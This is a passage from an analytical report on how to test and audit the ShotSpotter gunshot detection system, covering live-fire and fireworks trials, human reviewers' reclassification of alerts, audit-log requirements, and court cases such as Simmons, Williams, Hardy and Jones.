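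The shots must also be independent. If a building blocks the sound of one shot, it will probably block the next shot from the same spot too. Pittsburgh's 324 shots came from only nine positions, so they give less evidence about the whole city than 324 shots from different places would. Even if the testers had picked the nine positions at random, success at all nine would show only that the system works at more than about 72 percent of possible positions. A city with 100 rounds should therefore fire each one from a different place.

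### The trial in Redwood City

The Justice Department had paid for a more independent test of ShotSpotter two decades earlier, in Redwood City, California. *A Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* (Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues, 1999) describes how researchers tested eight sensors covering about one square mile in June 1997. They chose the locations at random, mostly from places where residents had reported gunfire, and randomized the weapon (a pistol, a shotgun or an assault rifle) and the number of blanks. Neither the dispatchers nor the vendor's technicians knew when or where the next shots would come.

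The system detected nearly 80 percent of the test shots. It located 26 of 31 shooting events, or 84 percent, with a median error of 25 feet. It located all 10 shotgun events, 11 of 13 pistol events and 5 of 8 rifle events, but these groups are too small to compare reliably.

The researchers made the test easier by avoiding rush hour, when traffic might have caused false alerts, but harder by using blanks, which produce a weaker signal than live rounds. They also had to change the location, time, weapon or number of shots for 16 of the 31 events, so the test was less random than they had planned.

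The researchers proposed 120 test events, the police offered 20, and they settled on 32, partly to avoid upsetting residents. The researchers later excluded the first event because of heavy media coverage. The system successfully located 26 of the remaining 31, so its true location rate could be from about 66 to 95 percent. The same success rate in 120 events would have narrowed that range to about 76 to 90 percent.

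These results are too old to be strong evidence of how well ShotSpotter works today. The company has since changed its sensors and software, and in 2011 it moved the review of sounds from local police to its own staff. But Mazerolle and colleagues showed that a city can run a test without telling the vendor where or when shots will be fired. Nobody appears to have published an independent live-fire test of ShotSpotter, or of Flock Safety's rival product Raven, since 2024.

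### Why gunfire alone can't measure false alerts

Police fired only guns in the Pittsburgh test, so it could not show whether the system would have reported a firecracker as gunfire. It measured detection and location but not precision.

That evidence would be useful because of how the company's classifier was designed and trained. Calhoun and colleagues explain that it classifies recordings from the two closest sensors separately, then combines the results in a way that minimizes missed gunfire. This is sensible when a person will review the sound afterward, but it lets through more sounds that aren't gunshots. The company also trained the classifier on labels its reviewers had assigned, usually without casings or video to confirm them, and Calhoun and colleagues expect some of those labels to be wrong.

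The researchers in Redwood City wanted to set off firecrackers as well as fire guns, but a local ban on fireworks prevented them from using firecrackers. They acknowledged that, without the firecrackers, they could not directly measure the false alert rate.

In Virginia, the assessors of SECURES could do both. The police supplied guns, bullet traps and fireworks, and officers banged pots and made other city noises. The assessors wrote the rules in advance and chose the times and places at random. In Hampton, SECURES detected 97 percent of the gunfire and raised few false alerts. In neighboring Newport News, it did noticeably worse. A good result in one city is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform in another, even one a few miles away.

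The Justice Department paid for other trials of SECURES. One began in Austin, Texas, in July 2001, according to the *Interim Evaluation Report on the Implementation of the SECURES Gunshot Detection System* (2002). *Gunshot sensors*, a list from the department's research institute, NIJ, includes another in San Bernardino County, California.

Despite Hampton's good test results, the assessors considered false alerts a significant problem for police in both Virginia cities. Both findings can be true if other loud sounds were much more common than gunshots.

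The assessors also found that requiring more sensors to register a sound would reduce false alerts but cause the system to miss more gunfire. The manufacturer summarized their work more optimistically, saying that false alerts could fall to nearly zero with a relatively small loss of detections.

### A fair test for false alerts

A city could combine the random assignment used in Redwood City with the fireworks used in Virginia. A fair test would need the following:

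- **Sounds that people confuse with gunfire.** Testers should use several kinds of fireworks, backfiring engines and nail guns, along with real guns. Pots and pans are too easy to tell apart from gunshots to be the main test.
- **Random times and places.** The schedule should include rush hour, bad weather and streets with tall buildings. A computer should choose the order, so that nobody can guess whether a gun or a firecracker comes next.
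- **Reviewers who don't know about the test.** The vendor can agree to a test at some point in the next two months without learning the dates. Its reviewers should receive the sounds among their ordinary work. A police supervisor would need to know the schedule to avoid sending officers to the test sounds.
- **A record of what the sensors heard.** If a firecracker produces no alert, the system may have correctly dismissed it or never detected it. Counting both as correct dismissals would make the system look better than it is, so the vendor should hand over its log afterward.
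- **Scoring rules agreed in advance.** These should state how soon and how close to the source an alert must be to count, and what happens if a real gunshot occurs nearby during the test.

The test would measure the share of other sounds that the system mistakes for gunfire. To convert this to precision, the city also needs to know how common those sounds are. If d is the detection rate, f is the share of other sounds that trigger an alert, and k is the number of other sounds for each gunshot, then:

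precision = d ÷ (d + f × k)

If a system detects 97 percent of gunshots, falsely alerts on 1 percent of other sounds, and picks up 99 other sounds for every gunshot, only about 49 percent of its alerts will be for gunshots. A useful test must therefore measure very low false alert rates. To show that the system mistakes less than 1 percent of fireworks for gunshots, testers would need to set off 299 fireworks without causing a false alert. They should keep the results for each type of sound separate, because a system that dismisses every nail gun may still mistake many fireworks for gunshots.

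Testing the reviewers separately would be cheaper, although it would not test the sensors. Testers could add recordings of known sounds to the reviewers' queue. *Certus Caliber Classification Gunshot Dataset (C3GD)* (Gurny and Quinn, 2026) contains more than 12,000 gunshot recordings from 45 firearms, but they were made in open areas, so testers would need to add city echoes or make new recordings. SoundThinking says it holds each reviewer to 99.9 percent accuracy every month. Confirming a rate above that would require a reviewer to classify 2,995 known sounds without a mistake.

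Other forensic fields have benefited from tests like this. Max writes that fingerprint examiners used to tell courts there was no chance of error. When researchers gave 169 examiners prints whose source the researchers knew, the examiners made one false match in every 645 comparisons. Examiners later began to describe their results more cautiously.

### Requests for an independent test

IPVM, a publication that researches security technology, asked to test ShotSpotter independently, but the company refused, according to the ACLU's 2021 post *Four Problems with the ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System*. IPVM's *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations* also mentions the request. Neither piece gives the company's reason.

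Clark answered the post in SoundThinking's *The ACLU Was Wrong About ShotSpotter® Technology*. The reply defends the product at length but does not address IPVM's request. It calls customer feedback "the best barometer" of effectiveness and cites the 97 percent accuracy figure, which is based on that feedback.

The MacArthur Justice Center has complained that nobody has studied how easily ShotSpotter mistakes other noises for gunfire. SoundThinking responds in *Why the MacArthur Justice Center Report is Wrong* that its customers' systems are tested "literally thousands of times every night". But those are everyday sounds, and a sound can test the system only if somebody knows what made it. The company cites no experiment with fireworks or other known noises.

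A vendor could have legitimate concerns about an outside test. A hostile tester might choose sounds that rarely occur in a city, but the vendor could help choose them. A hostile tester might also publish the locations of the sensors. Calhoun and colleagues note that courts routinely keep those locations secret because the owners of the buildings could face retaliation. But the testers don't need to know where the sensors are. Chicago could include such a test in its planned trials of a replacement for ShotSpotter.

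## Tracing how human reviewers change an alert

A system that locates test shots well can still send police a wrong alert, because people can change its output. A reviewer at SoundThinking can overrule the software before an alert goes out, and other employees can change the type of sound, the location or the number of shots hours or months later. Any such change after the software's first output is a reclassification. A city that wants to verify ShotSpotter has to check the software, the reviewers and the later edits together, because the software's error rate is a poor measure of the accuracy of alerts that people have changed.

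The company itself emphasizes its human reviewers over its algorithm. According to Burke, Mendoza and colleagues, in *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*, when chief executive Ralph Clark was asked about errors in the algorithm, he called the company's use of artificial intelligence "not really relevant" because anything published as a gunshot "has to have eyes and ears on it".

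### What reviewers look for

Most of what outsiders know about the reviewers' work comes from a confidential 19-page operations document. The Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* described it in January 2023. David Valdez, a former police officer who supervised one of the company's review centers, wrote the document in 2021. The company argued in a Chicago murder case for more than a year that it was a trade secret, until the court released it from a protective order. The public defender's office in that case says it sent several subpoenas for guidelines, manuals or scientific protocols, and the company produced no other paperwork. The company says it has other training materials, which it also keeps secret.

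The signs of gunfire listed in the document include sounds with the cadence of gunfire, a waveform that looks like "a sideways Christmas tree" (presumably a sharp peak that tapers off), and "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". Valdez added that a recording is sometimes so compelling that reviewers may let it override everything else.

These are judgment calls, and a reviewer can feel certain and still be wrong. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics expert at Montana State University who read the document for the Associated Press, said that some recordings are obviously gunshots, while others are just a "ping, ping, ping", and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot."

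One section of the document is headed "Adopting a New York State of Mind". New York's police had asked the company not to send them "probable gunfire" alerts, so reviewers had to label each sound as gunfire or non-gunfire. Valdez wrote that this makes reviewers decisive and "attempts to remove a doubtful publication". Outside experts thought that such guidance, with less than a minute for each sound, could lead reviewers to publish doubtful sounds as gunshots. It could also lead them to dismiss doubtful sounds, which seems to be what Valdez intended. But New York's contract penalizes the company for missed shootings and not for false alerts, so publishing is safer for the company. The company could find out which effect the change had by comparing how many doubtful sounds its reviewers published before and after it.

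### Whether review makes alerts more accurate

In 2021 the company said that its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90 percent of the time, and that it paid for the team because of the other 10 percent. When the Associated Press later asked whether that ratio still held, the company did not answer. The ratio alone can't show whether the reviewers help, because it doesn't show whether the reviewers or the software were right when they disagreed.

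If the software and the reviewer can only answer "gunfire" or "not gunfire", one of them must be right whenever they disagree. Let q be the share of reversals in which the reviewer is right. If reviewers reverse 10 percent of the software's answers, then:

change in accuracy = 10 percent × (2q − 1)

If reviewers are right in 80 percent of reversals, they raise the share of sounds classified correctly by 6 percentage points. If they are right in half, the share stays the same, and if they are right in only 30 percent, it falls by 4 points. Some reversals may only change a label from fireworks to thunder, which makes no difference to police.

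Tom Chittum, then the company's vice president of analytics and forensic services, said its data from millions of incidents "proves that human review adds value, accuracy and consistency". The company hasn't published those data, so outsiders can't tell what it compared the reviewers' answers with. If it used labels the reviewers had assigned, the reviewers would be right by definition. Planned gunfire and fireworks would give a fair comparison, provided the company kept both the software's answer and the reviewer's for each sound.

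A 2022 study of voice identification gives some reason to doubt that human listeners improve on software. Every listener in the study was less accurate than a voice-recognition system. Geoffrey Morrison, a British specialist in forensic voice recognition who worked on the study, said he didn't know whether the result would hold for ShotSpotter and thought the company should test it. The company added its own reviewers in 2011. Its employee Paul Greene explained at a court hearing two years later that it did so because the system sometimes gave false positives, since "it doesn't have an ear to listen."

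Agreement between reviewers and software is also weaker evidence if the reviewers know the software's answer. When Valdez wrote the document, reviewers could see the software's confidence rating and take it into account. The company stopped showing them the rating in June 2022, to give priority to signs "more highly correlated" with accurate assessment. This was a good change because reviewers who don't know the rating are less likely to defer to the software. It also suggests that the company has measured how well each sign predicts a correct answer, and a buyer would like to see those measurements.

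### Four shots or five in Rochester

Silvon Simmons's case in Rochester, New York, depended on whether a recording contained four gunshots or five. On the night of April 1, 2016, police officer Joseph Ferrigno chased Simmons down a driveway and fired four times, hitting him three times. Ferrigno said Simmons had shot first. Simmons said he had no gun. Police found a handgun a few feet from where he fell, but the DNA on it wasn't his. Both sides agreed that Ferrigno fired only four shots, so a fifth would mean someone else had fired.

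The history of the company's record appears in a ruling on Simmons's later civil suit, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York's *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2023):

| Time | Classification | Shots | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9:09 p.m., April 1 | Helicopter | 3 | Software |
| Shortly before 1 a.m., April 2 | Multiple gunshots, "per customer" | 4 | Robert Bresler, an employee |
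| By 6:52 a.m., April 2 | Multiple gunshots, with an earlier shot added in the notes | 5 | Bresler; Clark approved release of the longer audio |
| April 8 | Gunshots, in a forensic report | 5 | Paul Greene |

The system did not alert police that night because of a setting called "squelch mode". Bresler changed the record after Mark Wiater of the Rochester police asked the company to listen to a longer stretch of audio "for additional shots".

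Bresler's first edit was right. An officer had fired four times, but the software had counted three sounds and attributed them to a helicopter. The dispute is about the fifth shot, which Bresler said he heard about two seconds before the others.

Simmons's lawyers argued that Wiater's request could be read as asking the company to add shots to the record. They pointed to two non-police witnesses who had heard only four shots, and to inconsistent testimony about which employee found the fifth. Bresler, Greene and Clark denied altering the audio. Wiater had not told Bresler how many shots to expect, although Bresler had asked about the number for at least one of the incidents they discussed. The judge found no evidence of fabrication and dismissed the claims against the company.

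That was a reasonable conclusion, but it doesn't establish that the fifth sound was a gunshot. The recording contained five sharp noises. Bresler listened to it knowing that police wanted additional shots, and someone who knows that may be more inclined to hear an ambiguous bang as a gunshot. The company could have asked a colleague who knew nothing about the case to count the gunshots.

In October 2017 a jury convicted Simmons of possessing a loaded gun and acquitted him of attempted murder and the other charges. He had been in custody since the shooting. Judge Christopher Ciaccio threw out the conviction in early 2018 because it rested on ShotSpotter and the case "did not have buttressing evidence", according to the Democrat and Chronicle's *Judge tosses conviction of man accused of shooting at cop* (2018). Prosecutors said that without the ShotSpotter evidence they couldn't prove Simmons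 had a loaded gun, and Ciaccio dismissed the case. Ciaccio also found it "troubling" that the company had deleted the audio from before and after the incident, as its procedures allowed. That audio might have shown whether other bangs in the neighborhood sounded like the disputed one.

Simmons lost his civil suit when a jury found for the officers and the city in April 2024, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025). Clark and Dooher, in *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, presented the decision as a clear victory for the technology. The decision supported letting jurors hear the recordings, but the trial judge had not let company employees give an opinion on whether the noises were gunshots, and left that to the jury. The criminal and civil verdicts don't conflict, because prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Simmons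 fired, while in the civil case Simmons had to prove his own claims. An inconclusive fifth sound could have helped the defense in both trials.

### A firecracker and a wrong address in Chicago

At 11:46 p.m. on May 31, 2020, ShotSpotter's software in Chicago classified a loud noise as a firecracker with 98 percent confidence. A reviewer changed the classification to a gunshot, which the company says happened within a minute. The software is supposed to filter out probable fireworks before a reviewer hears them, so reviewers evidently hear at least some of the sounds it rejects, and an auditor would need to know which ones.

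That night Michael Williams, then 64 or 65, drove Safarian Herring, who had been shot in the head, to a hospital. Herring died of the wound two days later. Williams told police that another car had pulled up beside his at an intersection and a passenger had fired into it. Prosecutors thought Williams had shot Herring inside the car. They relied on the ShotSpotter evidence and on security video of the two cars, in which the other car's windows seemed to be up. Police had no eyewitness and found no gun at the scene.

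Both accounts include a shot near that intersection, so the reviewer was probably right to overrule the software, though the sensors could have picked up something else on a night of unrest. Reclassifying the sound as a gunshot couldn't establish who fired or from where, which was what mattered for Williams.

The dispute over the location lasted longer. The first alert gave an address on South Lake Shore Drive, about a mile from the intersection. In a forensic report in February 2021, company engineer Walter Collier gave an address on South Stony Island Avenue, the street where Williams had been driving. Williams's lawyers said the location had been changed to fit the prosecution's case, and several news outlets repeated the claim.

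The company's records contradict the most serious version of the accusation. The maps and coordinates in both the alert and the forensic report placed the sound near the same intersection. The company explained that the coordinates fell inside a large park whose official address was a mile away, so the software attached the wrong street address to a location that hardly changed. After seeing the full alert, the Associated Press added a correction in March 2022. ShotSpotter's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022) lists corrections by five other publications. Still, an officer who relied on the first address instead of the map would have gone to the wrong place.

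In July 2021 a judge dismissed the murder case at the prosecutors' request, for insufficient evidence. Williams had spent 11 months in jail. SoundThinking (2026) takes credit for his release. The company says it learned that the prosecutors thought the shot had been fired inside a car. It says it told them that ShotSpotter isn't designed to detect such shots and that the acoustic evidence didn't support their theory. It adds that police arrested Williams almost three months after the alert, and that the arrest report doesn't mention ShotSpotter.

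Brendan Max, Williams's lawyer, said prosecutors had never told him about this limitation, and that they dropped the charges two months after he subpoenaed the company's correspondence with them. The company declined to tell the Associated Press when during those 11 months it had contacted prosecutors, and without that date we can't tell how much credit it deserves for the warning. It also would not say why it had written a forensic report about a shot allegedly fired in a car. According to Burke and colleagues, that report contained information suggesting the system did work inside cars, and the company later said the system could do so under "certain conditions".

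Williams sued Chicago in 2022, and the city agreed to pay him $500,000 in early 2026. Williams accepted the city's offer before trial, with no finding that the city was at fault, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. He did not sue SoundThinking.

### Who set the 80 percent guarantee

Paul Greene, who wrote the forensic report on Simmons, also testified at a 2017 attempted murder trial in San Francisco. Police had found nine casings after an August 2016 shooting, but ShotSpotter had recorded 11 shots. The defendant, Michael Reed, claimed self-defense, and his lawyer argued that somebody else had fired the extra shots first. After police asked for further analysis, the company had also moved its location for the shooting by about a block. Greene agreed in court that the computer had been wrong.

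ShotSpotter then guaranteed customers 80 percent accuracy. Greene testified that "our sales and marketing department, not our engineers" had come up with that number, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a 'marketing' ploy* (2017). Greene added, "We need to give them a number." Clark told the newspaper that the 80 percent was a "subscription warranty" and that the system usually did far better.

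The company later complained that Vice, a news outlet, had twisted this testimony to suggest that marketing staff made up its accuracy rates. The company has a point, because Greene was talking about the 80 percent guarantee, not the 97 percent figure. A sales department can properly choose how much to promise, but a buyer shouldn't treat that promise as an engineering estimate of how well the system works. Greene also testified that nobody had retested the 46 sensors in that part of San Francisco since they were installed in 2008, although buildings had gone up and trees had grown.

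### The lawsuit against Vice

Vice published *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence from Gunshot-Detecting AI* in July 2021, drawing on court records from the Simmons and Williams cases and others. ShotSpotter sued for defamation that October and asked for about $300 million. It objected to 15 statements, including tweets in which a Vice editor wrote that police were asking the company to "fabricate gunshots from thin air".

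The Delaware Superior Court dismissed the suit in June 2022 (*ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC*, 2022). The opinion quotes Greene's statements in two trials. In the Simmons trial, Greene said that changing a classification on a customer's instruction "happens all the time". In the trial of Ernesto Godinez, who was accused of shooting a federal agent in Chicago, Greene said that customers ask the company to search for more audio "on a semiregular basis". In that case the system first detected two shots, and the company found five more after police contacted it. The judge concluded that there was a pattern of alterations, some at the request of police.

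The judge ruled that the article reflected the court records closely enough, that the tweets were protected opinion, and that the company had not shown that Vice knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He did not find that the company had fabricated any gunshots.

In an editor's note added later, which SoundThinking quotes, Vice wrote that ShotSpotter had not moved the Williams gunfire by a mile and had identified the same intersection in both reports. Vice also clarified that although the original Simmons recording had been deleted, the jury had heard a redacted copy with the five alleged gunshots. SoundThinking called this a retraction of the story's "core allegations". The correction about Williams was important, but the note does not withdraw Greene's testimony that the company changed classifications when police asked.

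### Three kinds of change

The word "altered" caused much of this trouble because it covers three different practices:

- **Real-time review.** A reviewer listens to a new sound and accepts or changes the software's answer within about a minute, before police visit the scene. The change from firecracker to gunshot in the Williams case is an example. The reviewer can be wrong, but has no suspect or police theory to fit.
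- **Correction on new evidence.** An employee changes the record because of something that wasn't available at first, such as a longer recording or casings found a block away. Collier's corrected address came from a closer look at coordinates the company already had, so it belongs here only loosely.
- **Change at a client's request.** An employee changes the record because police say it is wrong. Greene testified that the company had refused some of these requests, but that it typically trusts police customers to be "upfront and honest with us".

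One edit can fit two of these descriptions. In Rochester, a police request led an employee to listen to more audio, and he heard another bang. The company would call that a correction, but the note "per customer" makes it look like obedience to police. The difference depends on whether someone who hadn't heard from police would have reached the same answer from the recording.

The company's defense is that alerts and forensic reports come from separate processes. ShotSpotter (2021) says that forensic analysts spend an average of eight hours on an incident and use different tools, so they may well find more shots or a better location. That is a good reason for a report to differ from an alert. But the company also calls these reports "100% exact" on the number, timing and location of shots. To support this, it cites 190 court cases in 20 states in which its evidence had been admitted, rather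 than tests in which analysts had to count a known number of shots.

Police requests to review an alert matter most in court, because police have the most reason to ask when they are trying to solve a shooting. If the company moves the alert's location to match casings that police have already found, prosecutors shouldn't present the match as independent confirmation.

Later edits can also hide errors. In Rochester, ShotSpotter recorded a police shooting but sent no alert. Someone who saw only the final record, with its correct type and location, might count this miss as a success.

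### What the log must keep

An outsider can tell these changes apart only if the company keeps every version of the record. The Simmons record was better than nothing: it included the helicopter label, the time of the first edit and the words "per customer". A useful log would need the following for every incident:

- **The first output.** The company should keep the software's original classification, confidence, coordinates, street address and shot count, and add later versions without overwriting it. Coordinates and address need separate fields, or a corrected address will look like a gunshot that moved.
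- **The time of each change.** This shows whether an edit came before the alert, before officers reached the scene or after an arrest.
- **The editor.** The log should name the person and the employer, because city dispatchers and police could once make some changes themselves. It should also record what the editor already knew about the case.
- **The reason.** "Per customer" is too vague. The entry should include the customer's exact request, any new evidence and what the editor heard. It should include requests that the company refused, since an auditor can't tell how often the company resists pressure from the accepted ones alone.
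- **The audio.** The company should keep the original recording with a generous margin on either side. The NYPD's *ShotSpotter Impact and Use Policy* (2026) describes snippets that start one second before the gunshot-like sound. A snippet starting one second before the four shots in Rochester would have left out the disputed fifth, which came about two seconds before them.

The log also needs protection against tampering. ShotSpotter used MD5 tags, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If the contents change, the tag no longer matches. But in the Simmons case, ShotSpotter created the tag only when somebody downloaded the audio, so it couldn't reveal an earlier change. The judge was right that this showed only that tampering was possible. Calculating the tag as soon as the sensor's audio reaches the server, and giving a copy of the tag to someone outside the company, would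 make later tampering easy to detect.

With these records, an auditor could draw a random sample of edited incidents and play the original audio to new listeners who don't know what the police believed or what the company decided. If the listeners usually hear the same number of gunshots as the final report lists, the edits are probably sound. If they agree with edits made in real time but not with those made after a call from police, the city would know that the problem is in the later edits.

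## Using court cases to obtain and test the evidence

An auditor who wants to know how SoundThinking edited an alert usually has to ask the company for the records. A criminal court can order the company to hand them over, make its employees answer questions under oath, and keep its evidence from the jury if nobody has shown that the method works. Defense lawyers used these powers to obtain much of what outsiders know about ShotSpotter, including the reviewers' operations document and Paul Greene's testimony about the 80 percent guarantee.

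American judges use different tests to decide whether a jury may hear scientific evidence. Under the Frye test, named after a 1923 case, scientists in the relevant field must generally accept the method. Under the Daubert test, which the US Supreme Court set out in 1993, the judge weighs several factors, including whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it and how often it is wrong. Under California's Kelly rule, the method must pass the Frye test, a qualified expert must testify, and whoever applied the method must have followed the correct procedures.

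### Six shots or seven in Oakland

Nineteen years of Kawan Hardy's sentence depended on whether one disputed sound was a gunshot. In September 2018 an undercover officer in Oakland saw Hardy run into the street and fire toward a passing car. The officer heard "six or seven" shots, and a colleague heard about six. Police found six casings but never found the gun. According to the trial evidence, a revolver could fire at most six rounds. ShotSpotter recorded seven bangs, so if all of them were gunshots, Hardy must have used a semi-automatic pistol. The jury convicted him of assault with a semi-automatic firearm, which accounted for all but 8 months of his sentence.

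Hardy's lawyer had asked for a hearing on whether the technology was reliable. The prosecutor replied that he would use the recording mainly to explain why officers went to the scene, and told the judge, "I'm not purporting it to be shots." The judge admitted the recording without a hearing, and nobody from the company testified. The prosecutor then opened his closing argument by playing the recording and told jurors it showed seven shots.

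In *People v. Hardy* (2021), the California Court of Appeal ruled that the trial judge should have held a Kelly hearing once the prosecutor used the recording to prove the number of shots. The appeal court overturned the assault conviction but did not decide whether the recording was accurate. It told the trial court to hold the hearing and reinstate the conviction if the evidence passed.

Such a hearing could have covered how often the system reports a shot that nobody fired, for instance because of an echo. The result of the company's Pittsburgh test shows only how often the system misses a shot.

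### What the Nebraska judges accepted

The California judges found only one published American ruling on whether ShotSpotter was reliable enough to prove gunfire in court. In that case, *State v. Hill* (2014), the Nebraska Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction from Omaha. Two police officers had heard shots one night in February 2012 and driven south. A ShotSpotter alert redirected them north to a house where a man lay dead in the backyard. Thylun Hill was walking nearby and ran when he saw the police. They recovered a revolver he had dropped.

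Greene testified at a pretrial Daubert hearing that the company guaranteed to locate 80 percent of detectable outdoor gunfire to within 150 feet, and that it required its reviewers to identify 80 percent of 500 audio clips correctly. The company had run a live-fire test when it installed the system in 2011, with one of its own managers present, and had not run another since.

Hill's lawyers objected that nobody had tested the system blind, that Greene didn't know how many sensors were working that night, and that reviewers relied on subjective opinion. The Nebraska judges rejected all three objections. They wrote that nothing suggested the manager had influenced the test. They also reasoned that a broken sensor sends no data, so it couldn't have distorted a location that other sensors had agreed on. Finally, they accepted Greene's evidence that reviewers were well trained.

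The reasoning about location is sound, but training is weak evidence that reviewers can recognize gunfire, especially since they could pass the company's exam while getting one clip in five wrong. Greene's 80 percent guarantee covered missed and misplaced gunfire, but he gave no rate for false alerts. Hill's lawyers didn't press him for one on appeal, although error rates are a factor judges may weigh under Daubert.

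The gap mattered little in Hill's case, because other evidence confirmed this alert. Officers had heard the shots themselves, the body was where the system had located the gunfire, and the revolver contained four spent casings, matching the number of shots ShotSpotter had counted. The recording was useful mainly because it showed a pause of 3.8 seconds before the last shot. The judges cited the time between shots as more than enough for Hill to form an intent to kill, and his lawyers didn't challenge the timing.

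In *J.A.R. v. State*, a Florida judge heard from the company's expert that ShotSpotter could locate gunfire within 25 meters with 97 percent accuracy, according to a summary by The Firearm Firm, a law practice. The expert had already testified about the system more than 70 times, and the appeal judges approved the use of his testimony (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2023). If the 97 percent was the company's advertised figure, the judge was relying on a count of customer complaints.

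### A calculation the witness would not disclose

Cross-examination can reveal facts that an accuracy figure leaves out. *When Technology Testifies* (Mazzone, 2025) describes the trial of Lee Manuel Rios for a 2015 murder in Springfield, Massachusetts. ShotSpotter's automatic report placed five shots 200 to 300 yards from the victim's body. After police asked for a detailed report, a company employee reprocessed the data by hand and changed the shots' location to the address where the body lay.

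Rios's lawyer asked how the employee had determined the location. The company refused to disclose its calculations, but the judge let the employee testify. Under cross-examination, he admitted that he had discussed the case with police before settling on the location and had kept no record of those discussions. He also admitted that his report left out sounds and echoes that were essential to his analysis, and that he had selected some of the data manually.

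The state's highest court upheld the conviction in May 2025 (Hampden District Attorney's Office, *Supreme Judicial Court Upholds First-Degree Murder Conviction*, 2025). The judges thought the cross-examination had shown jurors the weaknesses well enough, and that the other evidence was overwhelming, including a witness's recording of Rios saying he shot the victim five times. The verdict was probably right, but nobody outside the company could check whether the new location was correct. An auditor would have to record that as a failed check, while the court could let jurors decide how much it mattered.

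Defendants don't always get to question anyone from the company. In *Commonwealth v. Weeden*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2023) allowed prosecutors to use a ShotSpotter summary report without calling the person who prepared it. The constitutional right to confront witnesses covers statements made as testimony, and the court ruled that the report was not such a statement. A detective with no ShotSpotter training presented the report and, as Mazzone notes, acknowledged that company analysts may update such reports with information from officers at the scene. Justice David Wecht agreed with the result because earlier rulings required it, but he was uneasy that prosecutors could use a report created six months after the shooting without calling its author.

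### Whether an alert can justify a stop

Judges also consider ShotSpotter alerts when deciding whether police lawfully stopped someone nearby. For a brief stop, an officer needs "reasonable suspicion", which requires specific facts but much less than proof. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), Judge Flaum of the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a stop in Peoria, Illinois, where police had received two alerts for five shots in total. Lexipol's case summary, *United States v. Rickmon*, adds that a 911 caller had heard gunfire and reported cars leaving, and that the first officer to arrive saw only one car on the street. He stopped it, and police found a gun.

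Flaum and his colleagues relied on all the circumstances together, so they did not have to decide how reliable ShotSpotter was. They said in a footnote, which the California Court of Appeal quotes, that they might have to decide that question if a single alert were the only fact supporting a stop.

Two uncertainties matter here. Let p be the chance that the alert was real gunfire, and n the chance that the person police found was involved if it was. Then:

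chance that the person was involved in a shooting = p × n

If n is 40 percent and every alert is real, the chance is 40 percent. If only a quarter of alerts are real, it falls to 10 percent. Judges don't set a numerical threshold for reasonable suspicion, but they can't weigh an alert properly if they consider only n.

Pennsylvania's highest court did that in May 2026. A Pittsburgh officer had received two alerts for five shots at about 2 a.m. and reached the address 10 to 15 seconds after the second alert. He saw Jamar Foster get out of a parked car and walk toward a house, while a woman in the passenger seat reached for her things. Nobody else was around. The officer ordered Foster back, later smelled alcohol on him, and arrested him for drunk driving. Foster's sentence was at most 60 days, but the arrest violated his parole and sent him back to prison for nearly two years, his lawyer told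 TribLive.

In *Commonwealth v. Foster*, five of the seven justices upheld the stop. Justice Dougherty (2026) wrote for them that the alerts, the officer's quick arrival, the empty street and the pair's behavior together justified it, though perhaps none would have alone. He rejected the prosecution's claim that this was a high-crime area, because the officer had said only that it had been a "hot spot" in the past. He did not ask for similar evidence about the alerts, because Foster had not disputed at the suppression hearing that gunfire had set them off.

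Justice Donohue (2026), dissenting in *Commonwealth v. Foster*, saw nothing suspicious in a driver walking from his car to a house or a passenger picking up her purse. That left only Foster's closeness to the alert, which she thought insufficient. She too had to assume that the alerts were correct, because the record contained no evidence about ShotSpotter's reliability. They probably were, since police reported finding casings beside the car and the passenger said she had fired her gun by accident. But the officer learned this only after the stop, so it couldn't justify the stop.

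When lawyers do raise reliability, judges sometimes accept an officer's experience as evidence. In a 2018 New Jersey case, a detective testified that he had never responded to a ShotSpotter report that was "proven inaccurate". His testimony could be true even if many of the alerts were false.

### Forty-one requests in Cook County

In *People v. Jones*, Justice Burke (2023) cited that New Jersey testimony as one example of why a defendant might need the company's own records. Chicago police had stopped Merritt Jones in November 2021 while responding to an alert for a single gunshot. They found no gun, but Jones was drunk and his license had been revoked. To challenge the stop, his lawyers sent the company seven subpoenas with 41 requests.

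The company answered 22 of them. It handed over the audio, the locations and status logs of the sensors that had picked up the sound, and articles on how the system works. It asked Judge Carol Howard to cancel the other 19, and she narrowed most of them:

| What Jones's lawyers wanted | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' names, training and test results | Qualifications, experience and training, without names |
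| Reclassifications over almost two years | Those in Chicago within three months of the alert, before or after |
| Software and algorithms | Nothing |
| Records for all sensors within a mile | The last calibration of the sensors that detected the sound |
| Studies of reliability | Studies of the Chicago system, or written confirmation that none existed |
| Reviewers' procedures | The policies that applied to this alert |

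The company refused to comply. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Asks Court To Hold It In Contempt* reported that the company asked the judge to hold it in contempt because it could not otherwise appeal right away. Judge Howard did so in July 2022 and fined the company $50. The appeals court upheld her order to produce the records but canceled the contempt finding and the fine, since their only purpose had been to allow the appeal. The contempt finding is therefore weak evidence about the company's conduct, but the company did lose the dispute over the records.

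The company had argued that its system's reliability was irrelevant because prosecutors had told Howard that the alert was not the reason for the stop. But the arrest report listed the alert as the reason, and Burke wrote that it was "not realistic" to make Jones trust that officers would give a different one when they testified.

The order required more disclosure than most outside checks obtain. Six months of citywide reclassifications could show how often employees changed alerts, and a written statement that no studies existed would settle whether anyone had tested the Chicago system. But Burke expressed no opinion on whether ShotSpotter was reliable, and limited the ruling to a case in which the alert appeared to be the only reason for the stop. Jones's lawyers also did not get the software, so they could not run it on their own sounds.

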